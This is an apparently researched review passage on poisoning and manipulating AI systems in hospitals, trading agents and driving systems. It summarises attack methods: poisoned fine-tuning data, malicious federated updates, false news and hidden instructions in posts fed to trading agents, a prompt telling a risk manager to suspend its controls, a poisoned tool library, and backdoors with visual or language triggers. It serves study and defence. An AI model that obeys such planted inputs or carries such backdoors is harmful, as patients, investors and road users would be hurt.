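The harmful recommendations became more common as the share of poisoned examples rose, and for CT scans and X-rays the effect levelled off only at about 75%. This seems to conflict with a claim by Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough regardless of dataset size.

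The difference may come from the kind of attack. Yang and colleagues wanted bad advice for every patient, so each clean example of the same task counteracted the poisoned ones. Clean examples do less to weaken a backdoor, and 250 documents were enough to plant one in the pretraining tests. Yang and colleagues also used a dataset of fixed size, where the number of poisoned examples rises with their share, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. Either way, a dishonest supplier of a fine-tuned model can poison as much of the fine-tuning data as they like.

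### One hospital in a federated network

Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model without sharing their patients' records. A server sends the current model to every hospital. Each hospital trains a copy on its own records and returns an update, which is the set of changes to the weights. The server commonly averages the updates, giving more influence to hospitals with more records:

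new weights = old weights + Σ (nᵢ/N) × uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the update from hospital i, nᵢ is the number of records it used, and N is the total across all hospitals.

A dishonest participant can train on poisoned records or alter its update directly. Suppose 50 hospitals have the same number of records, and 49 of them return a change of +0.02 to one weight. The fiftieth returns −2. The average is then:

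(49 × 0.02 − 2) ÷ 50 ≈ −0.02

One hospital has reversed a change that all the others supported, and the server then sends the corrupted model to everyone. Taking the median would prevent this, since the median is still +0.02. Researchers call such methods Byzantine-robust aggregation, after a problem about reaching agreement when some participants are dishonest.

The median is less useful against an attacker who keeps each false update within the normal range and repeats it over many rounds. It can also discard what a specialist hospital has learned about a rare cancer, because that hospital's legitimate update may look unusual. To compute the median, the server needs access to each hospital's separate update, which some privacy protocols prevent.

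Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which one of 20 to 50 hospitals makes a shared pathology model misclassify rare cancers. They estimate that detection would take over a year.

Abtahi and colleagues expect federated learning to become much larger in Europe, where the European Health Data Space is due to connect health data systems covering about 450 million people. The European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the detailed rules, and they want those rules to include robust aggregation.

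### Eight hypothetical attacks and MEDLEY

The attack on the pathology model is one of eight scenarios in the January 2026 analysis by Abtahi and colleagues. The others involve X-ray interpretation, medication advice, operating-room schedules, AI scribes, organ allocation, crisis triage, and a commercial model that many hospitals use. All eight are hypothetical, and the researchers have medium confidence in five and low confidence in three.

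The detection times in these scenarios are also estimates, based on expert judgement. They range from three to six months for biased operating schedules to three to five years for biased organ allocation. Many of the attack success rates behind the scenarios come from general image and language benchmarks, so they may not apply in a working hospital.

In the AI scribe scenario, the most elaborate, an attacker recruits 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe invented medical histories. AI scribes record the visits accurately, and the hospital later trains several other models on the records. The false histories could therefore affect diagnosis and scheduling without anyone breaking into a computer. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that paying the participants would cost $20,000 to $200,000, but they know of no precedent, and keeping a plan secret among hundreds of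 people would be difficult.

MEDLEY is a proposed system for detecting poisoned models. It runs several different models on the same cases, such as products from different suppliers or older versions of one product, and preserves their disagreements for staff to examine. If one model suddenly disagrees with the others about a certain group of patients, someone may have poisoned its training data.

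Abtahi and colleagues say that MEDLEY has not been validated as a defence against poisoning, and nobody has measured its false alarms or running costs in a clinic. Radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. If the models disagreed that often, a hospital with 1,000 scans a day would have 30 to 50 disagreements daily without any attack. MEDLEY is therefore supposed to look for unusual patterns across many cases.

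Like a vote between agents, the comparison would help less if all the models had read the same false entry in a health record.

### Privacy rules, regulators and known incidents

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy laws can make poisoning harder to detect. A hospital has to compare records from many patients to notice that hundreds of visits follow the same script. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) both place conditions on such analysis. According to the paper, most institutions avoid large-scale analysis of identifiable records because they worry about breaking the rules.

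Abtahi and colleagues note that both laws permit data analysis for purposes such as healthcare operations or legitimate security interests, and they describe the remaining difficulties as operational hurdles that hospitals can overcome. But they also write that the GDPR requires explicit consent for some automated pattern analysis, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

Privacy rules also don't fully explain the predicted delays in detection. Bias in organ allocation would be slow to detect mainly because outcomes take years to appear and the US has only about 40,000 transplants a year. Hospitals can run other checks without comparing patients, such as testing a model's vaccine advice on invented cases.

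The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI software that counts as a medical device. Abtahi and colleagues, whose account covers policy up to late 2025, say the FDA expects manufacturers to monitor a product's performance throughout its life and plan in advance how they will change the model. They say these measures mainly address drift, a gradual change in performance, and they want the FDA to require poisoning tests before approval.

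The cited FDA documents date from 2017 to 2023. In a January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA listed data poisoning among the cybersecurity threats manufacturers should consider. However, FDA guidance doesn't legally bind manufacturers, and this draft did not set a standard poisoning test.

No confirmed case of an attacker poisoning an AI system in clinical use appears to be public. This is only weak reassurance, because a hospital could mistake the effects of poisoning for ordinary bias, which can go uncorrected for a long time. Such bias in a race-based formula for kidney function delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation for decades, until the formula's removal in 2022.

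## Trading and payment agents

A trading system produces a profit or loss figure every day, while a hospital may take years to notice that an AI system is biased. The daily figure doesn't necessarily reveal poisoning, though, because decisions by an unpoisoned system also lose money.

### From a news feed to an order

Many multi-agent trading systems imitate the departments of an investment firm. In TradingAgents, a widely used research design, analyst agents read market prices, company accounts, news and social media. Two researcher agents then argue for and against buying, a trader agent proposes to buy, sell or hold, and a risk manager approves or changes the proposal. Other designs replace the researchers with a coordinator that merges the analysts' reports into one forecast.

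Suppose someone posts a false report that a regulator is investigating a chipmaker. The social-media analyst reports negative sentiment, one researcher uses this as an argument against the stock, and the trader proposes to sell. A risk manager that only checks for excessive risk would approve, because selling reduces the trading firm's exposure.

False reports get through because no agent has the job of checking whether they are true. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, reviewed 15 published trading designs and found none that recorded a news item's source or required a second source before acting on it. Some designs had agents vote or debate, which helps more with ordinary noise than with deliberate misinformation.

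Seven of the 15 designs had released code, and none of that code enforced a position limit or a stop-loss (a rule that sells once the price has fallen to a set level) outside the language model. QuantAgent's release lacked the risk agent that its paper describes. But these are research designs, and none of the released code can place an order, so a firm that deploys one has to write the order-placing code and could add its own limits.

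### Negative posts about one stock

Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, traced poisoned social-media posts from agent to agent in a simulation. Analyst agents for social media, news and company accounts reported to a coordinator, whose decisions went through a risk controller before execution. The system ran on GPT-4o-mini and traded only Apple shares, using data from November 2021.

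The poison entered at run time and made up 15% to 75% of the posts that the social analyst read. The results therefore do not measure how hard it is to get a planted post selected.

To measure the effect on each agent, the researchers compared its forecasts with and without the attack:

belief shift = average of (forecast with the attack − forecast without it)

A negative result means the attack made the agent more pessimistic. For example, if poisoned posts lower two forecasts from 0.6 and 0.4 to −0.2 and 0.0, the belief shift is −0.6. Increases and decreases cancel out, so the result can be near zero even when there are large errors in both directions.

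When all the planted posts were negative, the social analyst's belief shift grew from −0.78 at 15% poison to −1.41 at 75%. The coordinator's grew only from −0.41 to −0.59, since it also had reports from the other two analysts. But a coordinator doesn't always dampen an attack. When the planted posts were randomly positive or negative, the coordinator moved slightly further than the analyst at every poisoning level.

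Sua and colleagues also tested a single agent that read everything, and three other ways of coordinating:

- Two coordinators read all the reports and exchange views before a final merge.
- A "bull" coordinator considers only positive signals and a "bear" coordinator only negative ones, and a third agent merges their views.
- In "triangulation", three coordinators each concentrate on a different pair of information sources, and a fourth agent merges their views.

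The table shows the effect of negative posts as the poisoned share rose from 15% to 75%. Returns are for the whole month, in percentage points relative to the same system without an attack.

| Design | Final belief shift, GPT-4o-mini | Change in return, GPT-4o-mini | Change in return, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −1.15 → −1.39 | −5.2 → −5.4 | −4.5 → −4.7 |
| One coordinator | −0.41 → −0.59 | −0.6 → −4.4 | −1.5 → −6.1 |
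| Two coordinators | −0.28 → −0.48 | −0.3 → −1.4 | −1.5 → −1.9 |
| Bull and bear | −0.40 → −0.59 | −0.5 → −1.3 | +0.4 → −0.9 |
| Triangulation | −0.31 → −0.40 | +0.1 → −0.8 | +0.2 → −0.7 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the single agent lost the most at every poisoning level, which counts against the claim that more agents always mean more harm. The paper says the single agent was also the most brittle design with Qwen, but in its figures the one-coordinator system lost more than the single agent when at least 60% of the posts were poisoned.

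The bull-and-bear design reduced financial losses at high poisoning levels, although its final forecast shifted about as much as the ordinary coordinator's. In one example, the merged forecast was close to neutral, so the system held its shares when it might otherwise have sold them.

Triangulation reduced both the losses and the belief shift. The belief of one of its three coordinators hardly shifted, presumably because that coordinator focused on news and company accounts and so avoided the poisoned posts. The merging agent had instructions to discount outliers, which was risky because the outlier was the only coordinator the attack hadn't reached. In practice, the final belief shift was close to a plain average of the three coordinators' shifts.

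The financial results are less certain than the belief shifts because they come from one stock, Apple, in one month. If Apple's price had fallen steadily that month, false pessimism might have saved money.

### Attacks on different roles

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on each role in a simulated system based on TradingAgents. The system ran on GPT-4.1 and made daily decisions about bitcoin and four technology and car stocks, using data from 61 trading days in the first quarter of 2026, for a total of 305 asset-days.

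The attacker wanted the system either to buy or to sell. A day was eligible only if the unattacked system had made a different decision. For the trader attack, days on which the unattacked system had decided to hold were also ineligible.

| Attack | Access needed | Success, aiming for "sell" | Success, aiming for "buy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace 10% of news articles with false ones | Publish online | 21.8% | 19.1% |
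| Hide instructions in 10% of social-media posts | Publish online | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| Make one researcher argue for the target | Change the agent's prompt | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Reverse the trader's objective | Change the agent's prompt | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| Tell the risk manager to suspend its controls | Change the agent's prompt | 95.5% | 98.9% |

Each role in this table faced a different attack with different access, so Na and colleagues reject using the results to rank roles from safest to most dangerous. The risk manager also made the final decision, so no later agent could correct it. A fair ranking would need the same manipulation at every role. The result does show the danger of giving one agent both the safety checks and the final decision.

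The attack's success depended more on the asset than on the share of false news. Raising the share of false articles from 10% to 80% increased the success rate for "buy" from 19.1% to 30.6%. With 10% false articles, the attack succeeded on 54.5% of eligible days for Microsoft but only 4.9% for Tesla, which the unattacked system never recommended buying.

The test may have understated the threat because the false articles kept the numerical sentiment scores of the articles they replaced, so an agent could receive a strongly positive article with a middling score. But it may have overstated the threat if some of the changed decisions were ordinary variation. Repeated runs of the same attack differed by about 4 percentage points on average, and the researchers did not repeat the unattacked runs.

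### A false report with a credible style

In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (October 2026), Wang and Saxena studied about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks, mostly made by a single simple agent running on GPT-4o-mini. False information changed the decision in 62% of trials, compared with 14% for inserted instructions. Two short reports of misconduct by executives changed it every time, for all 15 stocks.

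Part of the gap between the 62% and the 19% to 22% in Na and colleagues' experiment comes from how success was defined. Wang and Saxena counted any change in the action or the number of shares, whereas Na and colleagues counted only decisions that matched the attacker's choice. Wang and Saxena's agent also worked alone, so no other agents could dilute the report. Random variation explains little of the 62%, since the agent made the same decision in all 150 repeat runs without false information.

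In a test on one stock, removing either the source attribution or the urgent wording from one of the misconduct reports reduced its success rate from 100% to 0%. Genuine breaking news has the same features, so a filter that blocked reports with these features would also block true ones.

The attack's success also depended on what the agent was about to do. A fake panel of technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it would have bought, probably because the real indicators already supported buying. The agent also usually ignored reports that named a different company, which succeeded only 7% of the time.

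Adding up to 240 ordinary headlines to the feed did not weaken the strongest false reports. None of those headlines contradicted the false reports, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a reliable outlet denied them.

More capable models helped only partly. Five strong attacks succeeded 65% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack when the false text was labelled as adversarial, but changed its decision in 46% of trials when the same text appeared as an ordinary headline. A firm that tests its agents with labelled attacks could therefore overestimate their resistance.

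### When a vote helps

In a separate experiment, Na and colleagues compared four ways of combining reports from a market analyst, a social-media analyst and a news analyst. They attacked one analyst at a time, using false news, hidden instructions in posts, or a changed objective for the market analyst.

In the voting system, the majority decided. In the revision system, the analysts revised their reports after reading one another's, and the system averaged the revised reports. The third system was a chain. The central system gave all three reports to one decision agent. The table gives the full results, with success rates in per cent.

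| Model and target | Attacked analyst | Vote | Revision | Chain | Central |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, sell | News | 0.7 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4.1, sell | Social media | 1.6 | 4.1 | 10.5 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4.1, sell | Market | 0.3 | 7.4 | 24.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4.1, buy | News | 44.2 | 14.2 | 41.6 | 23.6 |
| GPT-4.1, buy | Social media | 51.2 | 28.1 | 44.8 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4.1, buy | Market | 9.5 | 45.1 | 57.8 | 61.6 |
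| Qwen3-235B, sell | News | 4.1 | 29.0 | 23.2 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, sell | Social media | 11.3 | 15.5 | 4.9 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, sell | Market | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, buy | News | 43.4 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, buy | Social media | 68.6 | 85.7 | 65.5 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, buy | Market | 68.2 | 40.4 | 51.8 | 93.9 |

With GPT-4.1, voting almost completely blocked attempts to make the system sell, because the two honest analysts seldom voted to sell. It was much weaker against attempts to make the system buy, because on 44.6% of eligible days at least one honest analyst already voted to buy, so the attacker needed only one more vote. Disagreement between honest analysts can therefore help an attacker even when their errors are independent. When the attack reached two of the three analysts, the success rate rose to 68.7% for both false news and hidden instructions.

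The voting system also looked safe partly because it rarely traded. Without an attack, it chose to hold on 293 of 305 asset-days.

Na and colleagues summarised the layouts with a score for how much of a false signal should survive:

score = (1 − v) ÷ (1 + k)

Here k is the number of extra stages at which the system combines or revises reports, and v is 1 if the system votes and 0 otherwise. The score is 1 for the central system, 1/2 for the chain, 1/3 for revision and 0 for voting. The score correlates well with the average success rate of each layout (0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.88 for Qwen), but each correlation uses only four data points, and the researchers devised the score after seeing the results. Across individual runs, the correlation is only 0.18.

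Some of the Qwen figures also need careful interpretation. Qwen already chose to buy so often that the "buy" tests had only 45 to 106 eligible days. In the attack on the market analyst, the success rates for revision and the chain were 40.4% and 51.8%, yet the total share of "buy" decisions fell. This can happen because the success rate counts decisions that moved to the target but not those that moved away from it.

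Every layout still did better than a single agent against the "buy" attacks. With GPT-4.1, the attacks succeeded on average 70.2% of the time against the single agent and 29.1% to 48.1% of the time against the four layouts. With Qwen, the averages were 87.9% for the single agent and 60.1% to 82.2% for the layouts.

Some layouts also reduced the success of attacks in the study of false headlines, but their ranking differed from that in Na and colleagues' experiment. Attacks succeeded in 75% of trials against a single agent, 28% against a chain, 9% against a star and 74% against a debate. The star was the least vulnerable, although it resembles the central system, which was the most vulnerable layout on average in Na and colleagues' experiment. One difference is that the star's aggregator passed a cautious summary to a separate trader, whereas the central decision agent acted on the reports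 itself.

Debate failed because all the analysts had read the same false report, and two rounds of discussion turned it into an apparent consensus. The false claim appeared in some agent's output in every run of all three multi-agent layouts, but the star layout was safer because its trader usually didn't act on it.

### Why changed decisions did not track money lost

Na and colleagues also estimated what each attack would cost a simulated $100,000 portfolio. They changed one day's decision at a time and kept all the others the same.

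| Attack | Success rate | Average change per attempt | Median change per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive researcher | 47.6% | −$60 | $0 |
| Overridden risk manager | 97.2% | −$43 | $0 |
| Hidden instructions in posts | 26.9% | −$30 | $0 |
| False news | 20.5% | +$4 | $0 |
| Reversed trader objective | 15.9% | +$40 | −$85 |

Many changed decisions had no effect because the portfolio was always either fully invested or entirely in cash, so an order to buy did nothing if the money was already in the stock. A wrong decision can also be profitable, for example if false news makes an agent sell just before the price falls for another reason.

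Sustained attacks could do more damage. Without an attack, the voting system beat buying and holding the same assets by 12.3 percentage points, the largest margin of the four layouts. False news meant to prompt buying reduced that margin to 0.3 points. But the voting system had issued only 11 buy orders and one sell order, so it probably did well by staying in cash while prices fell. In a rising market, the same attack might have improved its returns.

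In a similar case from Wang and Saxena's study of false headlines, repeated positive misinformation over two months and six stocks made simulated accounts with $10,000 of their own money an average of $1,309 better off, and one stock accounted for most of the gain. Repeated negative misinformation left them $309 worse off. The positive campaign also increased the largest fall in an account's value by an average of 7.9 percentage points. A trading firm therefore can't assume that profitable agents are free of poisoning.

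### From one firm's loss to a market-wide fall

A false report can cost one firm money without disturbing the market, because another investor takes the other side of the trade. The wider market is affected only if enough orders go in the same direction to move the price. That price change can then harm investors who don't use AI agents and never saw the report.

The best-known example predates language-model agents. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported that explosions at the White House had injured the president. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes, according to figures that Wang and Saxena cite, and soon recovered. The episode shows that one false post from a trusted account can move a market, but not how much of the selling was automated. Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many automated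 systems read the tweet.

For their review of trading designs, Wang and Saxena tested whether current models would react alike. They gave three models the same simulated position of 300 shares, along with either an invented report of a regulatory investigation or one of four real hoaxes. The table shows how often each model decided to sell.

| False report | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
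|---|---|---|---|
| Invented investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, 2013 | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion report, 2023 | under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

The models reacted alike to some reports and very differently to others. Luna usually answered that the Associated Press and Pentagon reports needed confirmation.

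Gemini sold in 96% of trials when the tweet referred to "the President". When the tweet kept Barack Obama's name, Gemini sold in only 28%, and most of its other answers identified the report as a hoax or mentioned the 2013 hack. Famous hoaxes are a poor test because a model may remember them from training.

The researchers then used the measured decisions in a simulated market for one stock. Each agent held 300 shares and decided once every four minutes. The invented investigation caused a crash (a price fall of at least 5%) in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% with 200 and all runs with 300 or more.

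So few agents were enough because they sold so quickly. Two hundred agents held 60,000 shares in total. The same market could absorb a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes with a price fall of only 2.6%, but each agent sold all its shares in one order, and all the orders arrived within four minutes.

When agents made decisions at different intervals, from one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 still caused one in 97%. Giving the agents five different investor personalities reduced the crash rate to 4% for 200 agents, but 400 agents still caused a crash in every run. Both kinds of variation raised the number of agents needed for a crash but did not remove the risk.

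The simulated stock was thinly traded, and crashing a larger market would take more agents. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the agent-run accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but those 1,500 accounts would all have to hold the same stock, read the same report and react like the same model.

Wang and Saxena cite other research that also suggests language models make correlated decisions. In one prediction market, ten model-based forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. This is reasonably good evidence that many agents would trade alike on some false reports, but not that they have already moved a real market. The study of false headlines warns of the same danger, but it measured only one account at a time.

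A control that protects one firm can make a market-wide fall worse. When the simulated agents used a 3% stop-loss, the first sales lowered the price enough to trigger more sales, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. A limit that stopped agents from trading, without selling their shares, avoided this.

### Reported losses by deployed agents

Agents already trade with real money. Robinhood lets customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com have followed. Na and colleagues cite two reported six-figure losses by deployed agents, but neither is a clear case of poisoned market data.

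AIXBT, a cryptocurrency agent, transferred 55.5 ether to an attacker in March 2025. A headline in The Block put the loss at about $100,000 and attributed it to unauthorised access to the agent's dashboard. The AI Incident Database refers to "alleged" fraudulent prompts. If these accounts are accurate, the attacker took over the dashboard and didn't need to plant false news.

In the second case, Cointelegraph reported in 2026 that an OpenAI employee's agent had accidentally sent $442,000 to someone asking for money. Na and colleagues describe this as an unguarded action. The case shows how much money an agent with wallet access can lose, but a request for money is not by itself a poisoned source. Na and colleagues cite these reports without independently confirming the losses.

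Cryptocurrency agents are particularly exposed because nobody can reverse a completed transfer. Researchers have shown that planting false context in a widely used agent framework can trigger unauthorised transfers. Ordinary payment systems apply transaction limits, identity checks and fraud scoring whether a person or an agent makes the payment. These controls can stop an unusual payment even if false information has completely misled the agent, although a small payment to a plausible but false account might still pass.

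### What regulators have said

Financial authorities and lawmakers voiced concern about shared models and data before anyone had documented a market crash caused by language-model agents. Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England publicly warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent 13 questions to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), some of them about "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior" by AI agents.

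Existing rules cover part of the problem. SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with market access to block orders above set credit or capital limits. In the EU, the technical standard RTS 6 requires firms engaged in algorithmic trading to check orders before submitting them and to be able to cancel all unexecuted orders at once. The 15 research designs do not meet these standards because none describes complete limits of this kind outside the language model.

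The rules can limit the damage from a false report, but they apply to orders and don't require an agent to verify the news behind them. Limits at one firm also can't prevent thousands of separate accounts from each placing a small, permissible order to sell the same stock.

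## Vehicles and traffic systems

A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres every second, so its software has far less time to check whether a reading is false than a trading firm's software, which can hold a suspicious order until someone has checked it.

False data can come from inside the car, where several software agents may share the same tools, or from other cars, if the cars exchange sensor data. It can also come from a system that directs many vehicles at once, such as a traffic-signal controller or a taxi dispatcher.

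### How much driving language models do

Drivers are most likely to encounter language models in voice assistants. Volkswagen, for example, added ChatGPT to its assistant in 2024 to answer general questions. It has no part in steering or braking. That same year, the Chinese carmaker Li Auto gave customers a driver-assistance system in which a vision-language model advises a separate, faster driving network.

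*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) lists other models that people have tried in real vehicles. Talk2Drive turns spoken requests into settings for conventional driving software, and DriveVLM proposes a rough path that a conventional planner refines. LINGO-2, a model trained on driving data, has driven on public roads.

In September 2026, Ramabadran and colleagues gave four general-purpose models direct control of a Toyota Corolla's steering and speed. The course was 127 metres long and marked with cones in a car park, and the top speed was under 13 km/h. GPT-6 Astra finished on its second attempt, in about five minutes. Claude Fable 5.1 got 45% of the way, and Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't get past the first corner. Nobody attacked the models, but the results suggest that unmodified general-purpose models are still far from being able to drive in traffic.

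Each of these systems uses a single language model, alone or with conventional software. Teams of language-model agents that drive a car together are research designs, and the attack rates below apply to those designs.

### FuncPoison

In *FuncPoison*, Long and Li (2025) attacked two such designs through their tools, which are functions in a shared library. A function might list the objects around the car or predict where they will move. As with other tools, agents choose functions by their written descriptions.

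The attacker can change this library, for example by compromising its supplier, but cannot access the models or their instructions. They add a malicious function whose description imitates the format of a function call. Models tend to copy examples in a familiar format. The agent called the malicious function 98% of the time, compared with 34.5% when the description contained a misleading statement instead.

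In the first system, AgentDriver, four agents based on GPT-3.5 form a chain. The perception agent calls the malicious function and might receive a false report that the road is clear. It sends this report to the planning agent and to the memory agent, which adds relevant past experience and rules. The reasoning agent combines these results and passes its conclusion to the planning agent, which chooses a path. The planning agent therefore receives the false report both directly from the perception agent and through the reasoning agent's conclusion.

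The second system, AgentThink, works in a loop. A thinking agent decides what information is needed, a function agent calls a function and returns the result, and the next thinking agent builds on that result. A false result can therefore influence which functions the agents call next. AgentThink was originally a single model, and Long and Li divided it into agents for the experiment.

The researchers ran both systems on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. Each system planned a path for the next three seconds, which they compared with the human driver's. An attack counted as successful if the planned path hit something or deviated from the human's by more than a set distance.

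| System | Average deviation | Paths that hit something | Success at 3 metres | Success at 6 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDriver, no attack | 1.46 m | 0.25% | 15.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentDriver, FuncPoison | 10.52 m | 4.58% | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| AgentThink, no attack | 1.57 m | 0.31% | 16.3% | 2.4% |
| AgentThink, FuncPoison | 9.86 m | 3.57% | 84.2% | 79.5% |

The 3-metre threshold is too strict to be a good measure of danger. A car driving just 4 km/h slower than the human ends up more than 3 metres behind after three seconds. This may be harmless, and it probably explains why about one path in six "failed" without an attack. The 6-metre results are more convincing, because very few unattacked paths deviated that far. AgentPoison, the memory attack described earlier, did almost as well as FuncPoison against AgentDriver at 3 metres (80.6%) but much worse at 6 metres (50.6%).

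Fewer than one in twenty of the attacked paths led to a collision. That figure is uncertain because recorded traffic can't react to the car. A real driver might swerve to avoid it, or hit it from behind if it braked for no reason.

Long and Li argue that each turn of AgentThink's loop amplifies the false signal. Their results don't establish this, since they did not measure the error after each agent, and the looped system deviated slightly less than the chain. The best evidence for amplification comes from a separate test on AgentDriver. When the false result went straight to the planning agent, the attack's success rate dropped sharply at deviation thresholds above 10 metres. When it went through the memory agent, with or without the reasoning agent, the attack still caused deviations of more than 20 metres in roughly 30% to 40% of cases. Long and Li hypothesize that the agents in between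 reinterpret and reinforce the false result.

The most effective of the eight defences tested added instructions restricting the model's behaviour, but it only reduced the attack's success rate from 86.3% to 78.7%. All eight acted on the agents' prompts or memories, and none checked who had added a function to the library.

### Backdoors in driving models

Like a malicious function, a backdoor in a driving model can mislead other components that nobody has poisoned.

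*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) poisoned a world model, which predicts what a car's camera will record next. A separate action module plans the car's path from the world model's internal representation of that future. After fine-tuning on video clips of which 5% were poisoned, the world model learned to predict that delivery riders of a particular appearance would disappear. Each poisoned clip showed such a rider approaching in the first four frames and absent from the next four.

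In tests on nuScenes recordings where the rider was visible in all four observed frames, the rider vanished from the predicted video 92.5% of the time. In 90.3% of tests, the action module, which was trained only on clean data, drove on when it should have slowed or stopped. Both failures occurred in 86.2% of tests, so the action module drove on in about 93% of the cases where the rider had vanished.

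It also drove on in more than half of the remaining cases, where the rider was still visible in at least one predicted frame. The internal representation may have omitted the rider even when the video still showed them, or the action module may sometimes drive on even when the rider is represented. A developer who inspected only the predicted video could therefore miss unsafe plans.

Some backdoors in driving models need a trigger in more than one modality. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined graffiti on a building with a question in a different language from usual. They fine-tuned two small models that answer questions about driving scenes, one with 235 million parameters and the other with 769 million. The table shows average success rates when 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the training data was poisoned.

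| Trigger | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti and language | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| Language only | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Graffiti only | 30.0% | 11.7% |

The change of language accounted for nearly all of the effect. An outsider can paint a wall but normally can't choose the language in which a car's software prompts its model, so the attack is less practical than the 90% figure implies. The individual success rates are also all multiples of 5%, so each test probably had only about 20 trials.

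An attacker may want to delay a correct answer instead of changing it. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues trained two models to begin their answers with a long, irrelevant passage whenever a faint reflection appeared in the front camera's image. The success rate ranged from 0% to 46%, depending on the model, the reflected object and the passage. In one configuration, the average answer grew from 177 words to 229.

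The extra words could delay braking only if the car waited for the whole answer. But a model that normally writes 177 words is already too slow for emergency braking, so a sensible design would leave that to other software. The attack is a greater threat to slower decisions, such as choosing a route around roadworks.

A trigger that depends on a camera image may look different as the car moves. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) avoids this by using the movements of several nearby vehicles as the trigger. The attacker poisons the training data so that the car behaves unsafely when those vehicles follow a particular pattern. Training on the pattern alone caused many false activations, so a defender might notice that version of the attack when similar movements occur in ordinary traffic.

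All four of these backdoor experiments used recorded or simulated driving, with no real vehicle.

### Misleading signs

An attack with a misleading sign requires no access to the training data, and researchers have tested it on physical vehicles, though only small ones. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed a small robotic car behind another that blocked its way. A vision-language model received images from the first car's camera and chose whether to stop or continue. The researchers used software to select the wording and colours of a printed sign meant to make the model continue, and placed the sign either on the obstructing car or beside the route.

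| Model | Chose to continue, no sign | Sign on the other car | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o was the stronger model but also the more vulnerable one, the reverse of the HAM3 results. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to its better text recognition. In one case, its response included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, followed by the conclusion that it was safe to proceed because of the sign.

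The attack succeeded 81.9% of the time with GPT-4o and 51.3% with InternVL on images of real road scenes that the software had not used to design the signs. However, InternVL gave the attacker's answer in 33.1% of cases even when there was no sign, so the sign accounts for much less of its result.

*Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (2025) describes an experiment with another small vehicle, on a model track with an altered stop sign. This is weaker evidence about the effect of altered signs, because the researchers also gave the vehicle the malicious instruction directly as a user command, which someone at the roadside couldn't normally do.

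Like the warehouse's image agent, a car can't ignore all printed text. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sign that directs a car to turn right. The sign may be there to guide traffic around a roadblock, to point to a car park the passenger doesn't want, or to lure the car off a cliff.

Their defence uses one agent to report the text in an image and another to judge whether to follow it. In tests that included image editing and household tasks, the complete defence worked well on most of the seven models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, misleading text succeeded 0.7% of the time, down from 5.5% without the defence, and the system followed helpful text 100% of the time, up from 45.3%. When the researchers used only the reporting agent, the main model received the text without a judgement about it, and misleading text succeeded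 36.0% of the time, more often than with no defence.

Conventional traffic-sign recognition, which many cars already have, faces a related attack. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested altered signs on commercial systems. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than earlier academic tests had suggested. One likely reason is that commercial systems often remember a sign after detecting it.

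Suppose a car photographs a stop sign 20 times as it approaches and remembers the sign after one detection. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of photographs, independently of each other, would hide it throughout the approach only 12% of the time:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

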